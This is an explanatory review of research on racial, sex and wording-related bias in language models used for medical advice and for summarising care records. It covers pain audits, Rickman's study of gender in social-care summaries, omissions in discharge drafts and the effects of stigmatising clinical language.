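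An earlier pilot with four patients shows how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Repeating the original description changed 5. Without that repeat, the 6 changes would have looked like evidence of bias. The original runs used a differently worded prompt, which may have inflated both numbers.

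### The pain-management audit

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used many of these precautions to test whether models, like doctors, undertreat minority patients' pain. In their first study, four models that anyone can download assessed six cases of acute pain, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The prompt either stated the patient's identity ("a 38-year-old Black woman") or gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller.

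In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Copied ratings can't be used to measure bias, so the researchers removed the rating and described the patient's behaviour instead. They then compared each version of a case with the version about a white man, using the same random seed (a number that fixes the software's random choices) to reduce noise.

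No difference by race or sex was statistically significant after correction. One model, Gemma 3, rated white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's when only names indicated race and sex. But the study used two names for each group, and most of the gap came from one of the two white men's names. Other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker and only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. With only one name per group, this could have looked like a racial pattern.

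The second study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of the configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a clinician-written set in which the model decides whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high.

This produced 1,386 comparisons with the white man. About one test in 20 falls below the usual threshold of p < 0.05 even when there is no real difference, so 1,386 independent tests would produce about 69 false positives. These tests were not independent, because they shared the same reference patient, but the 25 results below the threshold are clearly not proof of bias. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. When the researchers corrected only within groups of seven comparisons, six remained significant,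 and all six favoured Black patients. The models rated their pain 0.15 to 0.17 points higher, or offered them an opioid about 10 percentage points more often.

A result that is not significant doesn't prove that there is no difference, because the data may also be compatible with a large one. To show that a difference is negligible, researchers choose a margin and check whether the whole range of plausible values lies inside it. The pain ratings passed this test easily, while the opioid decisions did less well:

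| Outcome in the Q-Pain cases | Margin | Comparisons shown to be within it |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 0.25 points | 237 of 238 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 of 238 |
| Opioid offered | 5 percentage points | 170 of 238 |
| High dose | 10 percentage points | 222 of 238 |
| High dose | 5 percentage points | 118 of 238 |

With only six cases, the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often strong opioids were recommended. It might therefore have missed a serious bias, such as a model recommending them for 50% of white men and 30% of Black women with the same injuries.

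Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the Q-Pain cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for a difference to appear. The clinician also recommended offering the low dose in all 50 cases, so they can't show whether a model wrongly gives opioids to some groups when it should withhold them. The audit detected no difference for opioids, but it did not prove that none exists.

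Recommendations differed far more between models than between patients of different race or sex. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose for the white man in 6% of responses, and Llama 3.2 did so in 93%. Gemma 3 also recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when run through a commercial service than as a compressed copy on the researchers' computer, although the two set-ups also differed in software and prompt format. The model a hospital buys, and the way the hospital runs it, could matter more to a patient in pain than any difference by race or sex that this audit found.

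Young and Matthews call their analyses exploratory because they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. The models also gave short answers to short cases, so the result may not apply to long records or other tasks. Triage audits, for example, have reported flip rates as high as 43.8%.

### Labels, names and dialect

An audit's result can also depend on how it signals identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through a label, a name, African American English or an earlier conversation, and gender in the same ways except dialect. A typical health prompt was a question about whether to see a doctor after two days of unexplained weight loss.

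For each of the nine pairs of model and topic, the researchers compared the verdict from each cue with the majority verdict. A single cue pointed in a different direction from the majority 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure how much the cues disagree, not how often they are wrong, because nobody knows which cue gives the right answer.

One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't link a cue, such as a name, to a group. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99% of users labelled as Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with typically Black names and 10% of those writing in African American English. A test based on names may find no bias because the model did not connect the name with race.

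The problem with using dialect to signal race is that it also changes the grammar and reading level of the request. One model, OLMo 2, never inferred that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. The effect on the patient is the same whether the model reacts to race or to grammar, but a developer would need to fix the two differently.

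### Rating and ranking

The form of the question might also affect how much bias is measured. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using names to signal race and gender.

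The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. The result was precise for triage ratings, which differed between Black and white patients by 0.003 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.015 to 0.021). It was less precise for triage rankings. To test their method, the researchers added artificial disparities to the rankings. The method estimated a disparity of 0.50 of a place as 0.48, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero.

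The clearest effect in the rankings came from list order. Models favoured the applicant listed first by 0.11 of a place, about twice the largest demographic effect, though the data can't establish that it was really larger. In an audit that always listed the white patient first, this preference could look like racial bias.

Side-by-side tests can also fail to produce informative rankings. When four files differed only in name, or only in a hobby, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what such requests were for, the models usually described them as tests of fairness or bias. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix files of different quality and balance them so that no group had weaker ones. In one side experiment they got this balance wrong, and Black applicants' ratings seemed to drop only because their names were on weaker applications.

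### Differences that medicine justifies

A changed answer can also be correct, as in the earlier example of pregnancy and abdominal pain. Sickle cell disease is more common in people of African ancestry, so ancestry can reasonably affect how likely a doctor thinks it is before seeing test results. A model that ignored sex or ancestry in such cases would score well on a counterfactual test but lead to worse care.

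Researchers can decide in advance which differences would be defensible. Bellibatlu and colleagues listed combinations of attribute and task in which a difference could be clinically justified, and excluded them from any claim of bias. Young and Matthews included a patient with sickle cell disease in their first study, then repeated the analysis without that case and reached the same conclusions. Deciding before seeing the results is safer because researchers could otherwise dismiss an unwelcome difference as clinically justified or count a justified one as bias.

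### Why most published studies find bias

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 peer-reviewed studies and reported that 22 (91.7%) had found bias. They caution that journals publish negative results less often. Suppose 100 teams test a model and half find bias. If 45 of the 50 teams that found bias publish, but only 5 of the 50 that found none do, 90% of the published studies will report bias.

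The count is also doubtful. The review's table lists four studies that found no significant bias or only minimal bias, which would leave at most 20 of 24. Several others had little to do with patient care, including one on advising students and another on legal text. The search ended in July 2024, and most of the studies tested models that developers have since replaced, such as BERT and GPT-3.5.

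Counting studies also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. Omar and colleagues could not combine the results into an average effect because the studies measured bias in such different ways. Their 91.7% describes what researchers had published by mid-2024, and a hospital can't use it to estimate how likely a particular model is to treat its patients differently, or by how much.

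## Bias in generated summaries

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for example by omitting a penicillin allergy, putting minor facts first, describing a patient's needs vaguely or sounding too cheerful.

### How a true summary can mislead

Suppose a social worker has written this invented record:

> Mrs Hall is 81 and lives alone. She has heart failure and arthritis, has fallen twice in the past month and has lost 6 kg since spring. She cannot get in or out of the bath without help. On Tuesday she turned a carer away because her daughter was visiting. She enjoys her garden and says she is managing.

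Two models summarise it as follows:

> Summary A: Mrs Hall, 81, has fallen twice in the past month and has lost 6 kg since spring. She has heart failure, lives alone and cannot bathe without help.

> Summary B: Mrs Hall is an 81-year-old who enjoys her garden and says she is managing despite some health problems. She needs support with personal care and turned a carer away on Tuesday.

A manager who read A would probably send someone to the house sooner than one who read B, though neither summary contains a false statement. B omits the falls and the weight loss, which are the best evidence that Mrs Hall is getting worse. It also omits her reason for turning the carer away, so she seems to resist help. B opens with the garden, and a hurried reader may take in little beyond the first sentence.

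The summaries also differ in how directly they describe a need. "Cannot bathe without help" is specific, while "needs support with personal care" could mean anything from help with buttons to a full wash. Finally, B has a reassuring tone, which can mislead, as can a hostile one. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, a simulation study of nursing care written by language models, warns that calling female patients "demanding" or "overly sensitive" may skew decisions about their symptoms.

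Summaries like B are evidence of bias only if the model writes them more often for women than for men with the same record. A test that records only a model's final answer would not detect this difference. Purkayastha and colleagues point out that a model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or pain to its explanation without changing its answer.

### Rickman's test on care records

The most detailed test of such bias comes from social care. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used records that social workers wrote between 2010 and 2020 to describe the needs of 617 older people in London. Their average age was 82.5, and 361 were women.

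Rickman had Llama 3, a model from Meta, copy each text with its spelling corrected and then rewrite the copy with the person's gender changed. "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", for example, and "she" became "he". A program compared the two versions, and Rickman discarded any pair that differed in the number of sentences or, gendered words aside, in the number of words in any sentence. Rickman also left out texts about domestic violence and texts that would not make sense after the change, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy.

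Four models then summarised both versions of every text. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (7 billion) dated from 2024. Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. Each model generated summaries at six maximum lengths, for a total of 29,616 summaries.

The first comparison was of sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording is. Rickman tried three scoring programs on the original texts and dropped one because it scored the male and female versions of the same text differently. The other two were Regard, which its developers designed to detect demographic bias, and SiEBERT, which learned mainly from reviews and social media posts. Both score text from 0 to 1. The table gives the average score for women minus the average for men, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant:

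| Model | Regard | SiEBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.007* | +0.042* |
| Llama 3 | −0.002 | −0.006 |
| BART | −0.004 | +0.009* |
| T5 | −0.005* | −0.010* |

Gemma's summaries were slightly more positive about women. In a care record, a positive summary can understate a person's needs, which councils use to allocate care. But the differences were small, and the two programs' scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.09). The scores therefore suggest that Gemma's summaries differed by gender, but they don't show how.

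For that, Rickman counted words. The original texts used each term equally often for men and women, so any difference in the counts came from the summarising:

| Terms about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
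| Subjective judgements | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. Both differences were significant after correction for the number of tests, as was the difference in physical appearance terms. None of Llama 3's differences was significant, and its counts of physical health terms for men and women were within 1% of each other.

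Individual words followed the same pattern. In Gemma's summaries, "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for women. "Despite" was more common for women (753 times, compared with 478 for men), often in statements that a woman was coping despite her impairments. In Llama 3's summaries, no word's frequency differed significantly between men and women.

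One of the largest differences was in the word "text", which Gemma used 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. This was because it often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while a man's summary was more likely to begin with the man himself. When a summary has a maximum length, words about the document may replace words about the patient.

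These pairs come from Gemma's summaries of the same records:

| Version about a man | Version about a woman |
|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |
| "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "independent and able to maintain her personal care" |

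When a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, the model may have omitted it from the woman's or invented it for the man. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original text and found 18 inventions out of about 1.6 million possible ones. Of these, 11 were about women. The gap in Gemma's summaries therefore came mainly from omission.

The older models' summaries also differed by gender, but less consistently. BART used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men, but "anxious" once for women and 30 times for men. It used "disabled" only for women, the opposite of Gemma's pattern. It also mentioned dogs significantly more often for women, which doesn't fit a stereotype about care. One woman's summary included a sentence about her "unwise decisions" that was missing from the man's. Rickman notes that "unwise" was too rare for the difference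 to be significant (12 uses for women and 5 for men), but that one such remark could affect how a care worker treats someone.

Later accounts have mixed up these results. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* calls the study the clearest demonstration of algorithmic bias, but states that Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Gemma's main fault was vagueness, and BART was the model that used "emotional" more often for women than for men.

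### How much weight the study can bear

The records were real, the two versions were closely matched, and the pattern did not depend on one measure. Rickman found similar results with several other statistical methods and in about 400 invented case notes. Counting words also avoids using a second language model as a judge, and Liu and colleagues found that such judges often disagree.

However, the average effect was small. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the gap in physical health terms amounts to one extra term in every five or six summaries of men. "Complex" appeared in fewer than 5% of the men's summaries, and both "able" and "unable" were more common for men. The tests for themes treated every word as independent evidence, even though each record contributed six summaries, so they probably overstate how certain the differences are.

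The paired examples are the most alarming part of the study but its weakest evidence, because Rickman picked them to illustrate the differences. The models' output was also partly random, so any one pair might differ by chance. Differences in the totals over thousands of summaries are much less likely to be due to chance.

Llama 3 wrote both versions of every record and was then found to be the fairest summariser. A model may handle its own wording more consistently than another model's, which would make Llama 3 look fairer than it is. This is less of a problem for the finding about Gemma, because Llama 3 wrote both of the versions Gemma summarised. Rickman also cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so the model's good result may not carry over to other tasks.

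The texts were 200 to 500 words long, far shorter than a full care record. None of the tests measured the order of the facts in a summary. Both newer models are small by current standards. AlphaGalileo's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, a press release about the study, acknowledges that nobody outside the councils knows which models they use.

The study also did not observe any care decisions. Rickman thinks that meeting the person would only partly correct the false impression. In a March 2025 working paper, Rickman adds that summaries will be most useful to workers who don't yet know the case, such as managers deciding whom to visit first. Those readers are also the least able to tell that something is missing.

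### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Rickman's test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), which examined how open-source models summarise life-story interviews. The summaries stressed work for Black women and leisure for white women, and identified self-awareness as a value less often for Black men. They also made events sound more positive than the speakers had, and psychologists who read them noticed similar problems. Larger models did not necessarily do better, and they may have done worse in the more interpretive part of the analysis.

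The study used life stories, not medical records, and different people told them, so some of the differences in emphasis could reflect what the speakers said. It is still a reason not to assume that bias in summaries disappears as models grow. Docking and colleagues found that newer reasoning models exaggerate the links between race and disease, but those models were inventing patients, not summarising real ones. The pain audit by Young and Matthews, however, found almost no differences by race or sex in 17 models. Only a test of the specific product can show whether a summariser that a hospital buys today plays down women's needs.

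### How often summaries go wrong in use

Omissions are common in live use, which makes a difference in omissions between groups matter more. From August to October 2025, 11 physicians at a Stanford Health Care unit received a draft summary of each patient's hospital stay every morning. MedAgentBrief, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the drafts from the physicians' notes. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the physicians were free to ignore the drafts. They used them in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

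The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content (hallucinations) in 2. They judged that 88 of the unedited drafts had no potential for harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. The other 11 could have caused mild harm, though the physicians thought this unlikely in most cases.

The draft with the highest harm rating shows how an omission can make a true sentence misleading. It stated that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment or that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Two independent reviewers decided that the draft posed no risk.

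TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers on what the drafts omitted. Some lacked plans for stable long-term conditions, and some did not convey that the diagnosis was uncertain. The physicians also counted details as omissions when the drafts included them but did not emphasize them enough.

These rates may be too low for the drafts as a whole. Of the 100 drafts with feedback, 88 came from the 219 that physicians had used and only 12 from the 165 they had not used. Physicians may have rejected the worst drafts. The sample is also too small to reveal bias. If it had covered 50 men and 50 women, and the drafts had omitted something for 20% of the men and 30% of the women, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

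An earlier test of Epic's chart summary tool found a similar balance of errors. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, on 147 summaries. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations 5 times. The tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 and could process only 8,192 tokens, so some notes did not fit. But physicians also found that the tool left out facts from notes it had summarised, such as a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant.

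One of the ten physicians suspected bias when a summary left out a woman's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe mood disorder linked to the menstrual cycle, even though doctors had changed her medication because of it. The physician asked whether the model tended to leave out symptoms that affect women. One case isn't enough to tell, and a counterfactual test like Rickman's can't be used because men don't have the condition. Researchers would have to compare how often summaries omit the disorder with how often they omit other conditions of similar importance.

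Doctors also leave information out of summaries. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Reviewers who did not know which was which found no difference in overall quality, although the model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies. Invented content was equally likely in both. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, and reviewers rated the AI's summary higher in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it had kept important information.

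### Why readers and accuracy scores miss omissions

An omitted diagnosis is harder to catch than an invented one. A reader can see an invented diagnosis in the summary and check it, but finding an omission means reading the whole record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Kahl and colleagues make the same point and recommend summaries as a starting point when time is short, but not as a replacement for reading the chart.

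Many automatic safeguards do not detect facts missing from a summary. According to Epocrates, MedAgentBrief checked its drafts for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note. These links let a physician verify what is in the draft, but they do not show what was left out. VeriFact, a Stanford program that checks AI-written notes against the patient's record, can detect inaccuracies but not omissions, according to the health technology outlet HLTH (2026).

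MedAgentBrief argues that physicians could identify the omissions when they reviewed the drafts. But those physicians were treating the patients, and a family doctor who receives the summary a week later lacks their knowledge of the case. A summary can also include facts that a physician would have missed. April Liang, one of the researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients whom she met shortly before they left hospital. One draft mentioned anaemia that had not been central to the stay but that the patient's regular doctors needed to know about. This benefit depends on which facts the system selects, and that same selection could be biased.

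Accuracy scores can miss a difference between groups even when researchers score each group separately. Suppose every record contains ten facts and a model's summaries keep eight. For men the model drops a hobby and a neighbour's name, and for women it drops a fall and a diagnosis. Both groups' summaries score 80%, but only the women's omit information that affects their care.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, found a large loss of this kind in summaries of medical research. Age matters there because a drug that is safe for adults may harm children. The researchers collected 44 published reviews, each about children, adults or older adults, and gave three models the abstracts of the studies behind each review. The models had to write the review's abstract. If G is the set of age descriptions in the published abstract and S is the set in the model's version,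 then

retention = |S ∩ G| / |G|

A retention of 1 means that the model kept every description. The researchers also calculated BERTScore, a common measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Each cell below gives retention first and BERTScore second:

| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.97 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.98 / 0.82 |
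| Longformer | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.81 |

Longformer kept 95% of the age descriptions for older adults but only 45% for adults, yet its BERTScore barely changed. Age descriptions make up only a few words of an abstract, so losing them hardly affects a score that measures the similarity of the whole text.

All three models did worst on adults, although other groups are more often neglected in medicine. This may be because authors treat adults as the default and mention their age less prominently. The evidence for the gap is limited because there were only 14 or 15 reviews for each age group, the reviews covered different subjects, and the significance tests compared the models with one another rather than the age groups. Telling the models which age group the studies covered did not reliably help. Qwen kept more of the descriptions for adults but also invented more, while GPT-4.1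 nano's retention for adults fell from 0.81 to 0.62.

A single score can also combine different skills. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split physicians' discharge summaries into content that earlier notes supported and content that they did not, such as new plans for care after discharge. Two models' summaries overlapped far more with the supported content (0.255 and 0.236) than with the rest (0.030 and 0.026). A model's score on one part for a given patient was only weakly related to its score on the other. A combined score would therefore be a poor guide to whether a patient's follow-up plan was missing.

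A better test, used in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), has clinicians list the key facts that a summary of a given record must contain, then checks whether each one is there. Applied to pairs of records like Rickman's, this method could measure how often summaries keep a fall or a diagnosis for women and for men. The checker might still accept "health complications" as a mention of delirium, so the list also has to specify how precisely the summary must state each fact.

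## How wording in the record changes the model's advice

The wording of a record can affect a model's advice even when the facts stay the same. If clinicians often wrote "claims" or "insists" about patients whose pain they then undertreated, a model trained on their notes is more likely to recommend a weaker painkiller when a record contains those words. This can cause unequal care if clinicians use such words more often for some groups than for others, even when the model isn't given a patient's race or sex.

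*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) found stigmatising language, meaning wording that doubts, blames or disparages the patient, in 1 in 40 hospital admission notes. It was more common in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which physicians' notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of containing such language. The totals depend heavily on the definition, and *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites figures of 42.8% to 59.1% for some types of note.

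### Clues to race in redacted notes

Ordinary words can also reveal a patient's race. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted every explicit mention of race from nursing notes about some 58,000 patients in Boston and New York, then trained models to tell Black patients from white patients. When comparing a random Black patient with a random white patient, the best model gave the Black patient the higher probability of being Black 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York, compared with 50% for guessing. Forty-two physicians who read ten of the Boston notes were right 54% of the time, and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses.

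Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, but others were not. In Boston, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of married white women and 50% of married Black women. In New York, nurses used "demanding" for 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients. Words for bruising and redness suggested that a patient was white, possibly because nurses miss these signs on darker skin.

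To test whether such clues could carry bias, Adam and colleagues invented a treatment decision that favoured white patients and trained a simple word-counting model on the redacted notes. An invented gap of 10 percentage points led to a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a gap of 30 points led to one of nearly 10. The model therefore reproduced about a third of the bias, even though the notes did not state patients' race.

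Large language models respond to similar clues. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared models' responses to African American English and Standardized American English without stating the speaker's race. The models associated African American English with worse stereotypes than they expressed when asked directly about African Americans, and these associations affected their decisions about people. The study did not test medical advice. Models can show more dialect bias when they compare speakers side by side, according to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026).

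### Notes that doubt, blame or disparage

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested the effect of stigmatising language on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Clinical experts wrote one neutral case for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers then replaced up to 21 passages in each case, seven of each type below. The examples come from the sickle cell case:

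| Type | Neutral wording | Stigmatising wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Disparagement | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" |

Each case had 15 wordings. One was neutral, five mixed the types of stigmatising language (1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 passages), and three used each type alone (1, 4 or 7 passages). The researchers combined each wording with 128 versions of the patient's name, age, sex and other characteristics, for a total of 69,120 queries. The model chose one of four treatments. For sickle cell pain, these ranged from ketorolac, which is not an opioid, to a high dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. The least intensive option scored 0, the two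 middle ones 50 and the most intensive 100.

All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single passage was enough for a statistically significant shift, and treatment scores fell further as the amount of stigmatising language increased. Language expressing doubt lowered the scores the most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which has no objective test, and smallest for sickle cell disease. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted most and GLM-5 least, and some models' decisions stayed fairly stable in some conditions.

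The models also completed a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes, such as how much they respect the patient and how likely they think the patient is to exaggerate. Every model's score fell sharply in every condition, and blame had the largest effect. These answers could matter if a hospital uses the model to write to patients, though they don't show that a model has attitudes.

Stigmatising language affected the results far more than race, sex or age did. This fits the largely null result of the pain audit by Young and Matthews. But the comparison is uneven, because changing the patient's identity altered a few words, while using stigmatising language altered up to 21 passages.

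The direction of the effect is convincing, but its cause is less clear because the paired notes also differ in content. In the neutral fibromyalgia note, the patient hopes a drug will allow him to exercise, while in the other he refuses to exercise unless he gets one. A doctor might reasonably respond to that difference. The scores also measure how intensive the care is, not whether it is right, and an MRI scan plus a surgical referral is not always the best response to knee pain. The 128 versions are near-copies of the same four cases, so statistical significance here is weak evidence about how other cases would turn out.

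### The same wording and human clinicians

The sickle cell case resembles one from an earlier experiment on people. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents to read a neutral or a stigmatising note about the same invented patient. Those who read the stigmatising note had more negative attitudes towards the patient (20.6 against 25.6 on a scale from 7 to 35), and the residents among them chose less intensive pain treatment (5.56 against 6.22 on a scale from 2 to 7). Even trainees who recognised the language as stigmatising tended to treat the pain less aggressively, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter*.

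Models and trainees therefore shift in the same direction. Huang and colleagues write that models "exacerbate" human bias, but they did not give their cases to clinicians, and the two studies scored treatment differently, so these results don't show whether models or trainees shift more.

The effect on people is harder to find outside experiments. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* examined 221 hospital encounters and found no significant link between stigmatising language and starting addiction medication, leaving against medical advice, cost or readmission. However, most of the stigmatising language was the word "abuse", which is milder than the wording in the experiments, and a sample this small could miss a moderate effect.

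### Typos, tone and gender

The way patients write can also affect a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of edits to health questions from 61 invented cancer patients and 147 Reddit users. Some edits changed the patient's gender or tone, while others added typos or extra spaces that someone with limited English or little computer experience might leave in a message. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician or having a test or referral.

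They also reran the unedited messages and subtracted this noise floor from the flip rate. The table shows what remained for advice to manage at home, in percentage points:

| Edit | Extra changes in advice | Extra wrong advice to stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
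| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Colourful language clearly affected the model's advice. The result for gender is weaker, because putting the message in lower case changed the advice almost as often as swapping the patient's gender did. Much of the 7.8 points may therefore reflect the model's sensitivity to any edit.

After most edits, women were more likely than men to lose a recommendation to see a clinician. A similar gap appeared when the researchers removed all gender markers and grouped patients by the gender the model inferred. But the men and women had written about different problems, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of gender. A small model, Llama 3 8B, classified all the answers, and such models can be unreliable classifiers. Overall accuracy did not change, so gains elsewhere must have offset the extra errors in one direction.

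A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared 7,356 judgements from ten physicians with 226,191 answers from five models. On unedited cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). Colourful language cut its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. Even in cases where the physicians' majority gave the same advice before and after the edit, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5 lost 13.0, while MedGemma lost only 1.3. The physicians' own accuracy barely changed in these cases, but selecting them this way almost guaranteed that.

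The two studies differ on which patients are at risk. The first emphasised patients who lose care they need, while the second found that models recommend unnecessary care more often than physicians do, and that edits often make them do so more. Wording clearly changes these models' advice, but it does not always reduce care. Developers have since released much stronger models than those tested in either study.

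### Patients' own words

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested whether models diagnose less accurately when patients describe their illness themselves. A Gemini model retold 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient under financial and work strain, and a patient who refers to family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. A second step checked that each retelling kept every original fact. Three physicians reviewed 100 of the cases and found no missing or altered facts.

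Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the exam questions. On average, they answered 63.5% correctly in the clinician's voice, 54.6% in the financial-strain voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. They made 26% more errors on average with the two patient voices than with the clinician's, and every model did worse with both. Larger models were more accurate, but the gap between the clinician's voice and the patients' voices was no smaller for them.

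In one case, a patient with a form of dementia called Pick's disease said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Most models then diagnosed Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. Most chose the correct diagnosis when the clinician wrote instead that the patient had no hallucinations.

The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinician's and often contained extra details. Neither difference explained the gap. In 84 cases, the patient's version happened to include the full original text, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower. But the researchers used a more random setting to generate the patients' versions, so they don't claim that voice alone caused the errors. The voices were also imitated by a model, and no one from the communities concerned checked them.

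### How a phrase can return

Stigmatising wording could pass from one note to the next through a model's summary. Suppose the man in the sickle cell case cannot collect his hydroxyurea, a drug that prevents pain crises, because he has moved and must wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop. His doctor writes that he is "poorly compliant with hydroxyurea". A year later he arrives at an emergency department in pain, and a model summarises his record as "sickle cell disease, poorly compliant". The physician gives him less pain relief and writes "history of non-compliance". The record now contains two notes that seem to confirm each other but don't explain why he went without the drug, and a developer later trains a new model on both.

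| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician writes the phrase | Observed | Counts of real notes |
| A model repeats it in a summary | Inferred | No direct measurement |
| A reader gives less treatment | Observed in invented cases | Experiments on trainees and models |
| The phrase enters the next note | Partly observed | Clinicians' edits of AI drafts |
| A later model learns from it | Inferred | A simulation with invented decisions |

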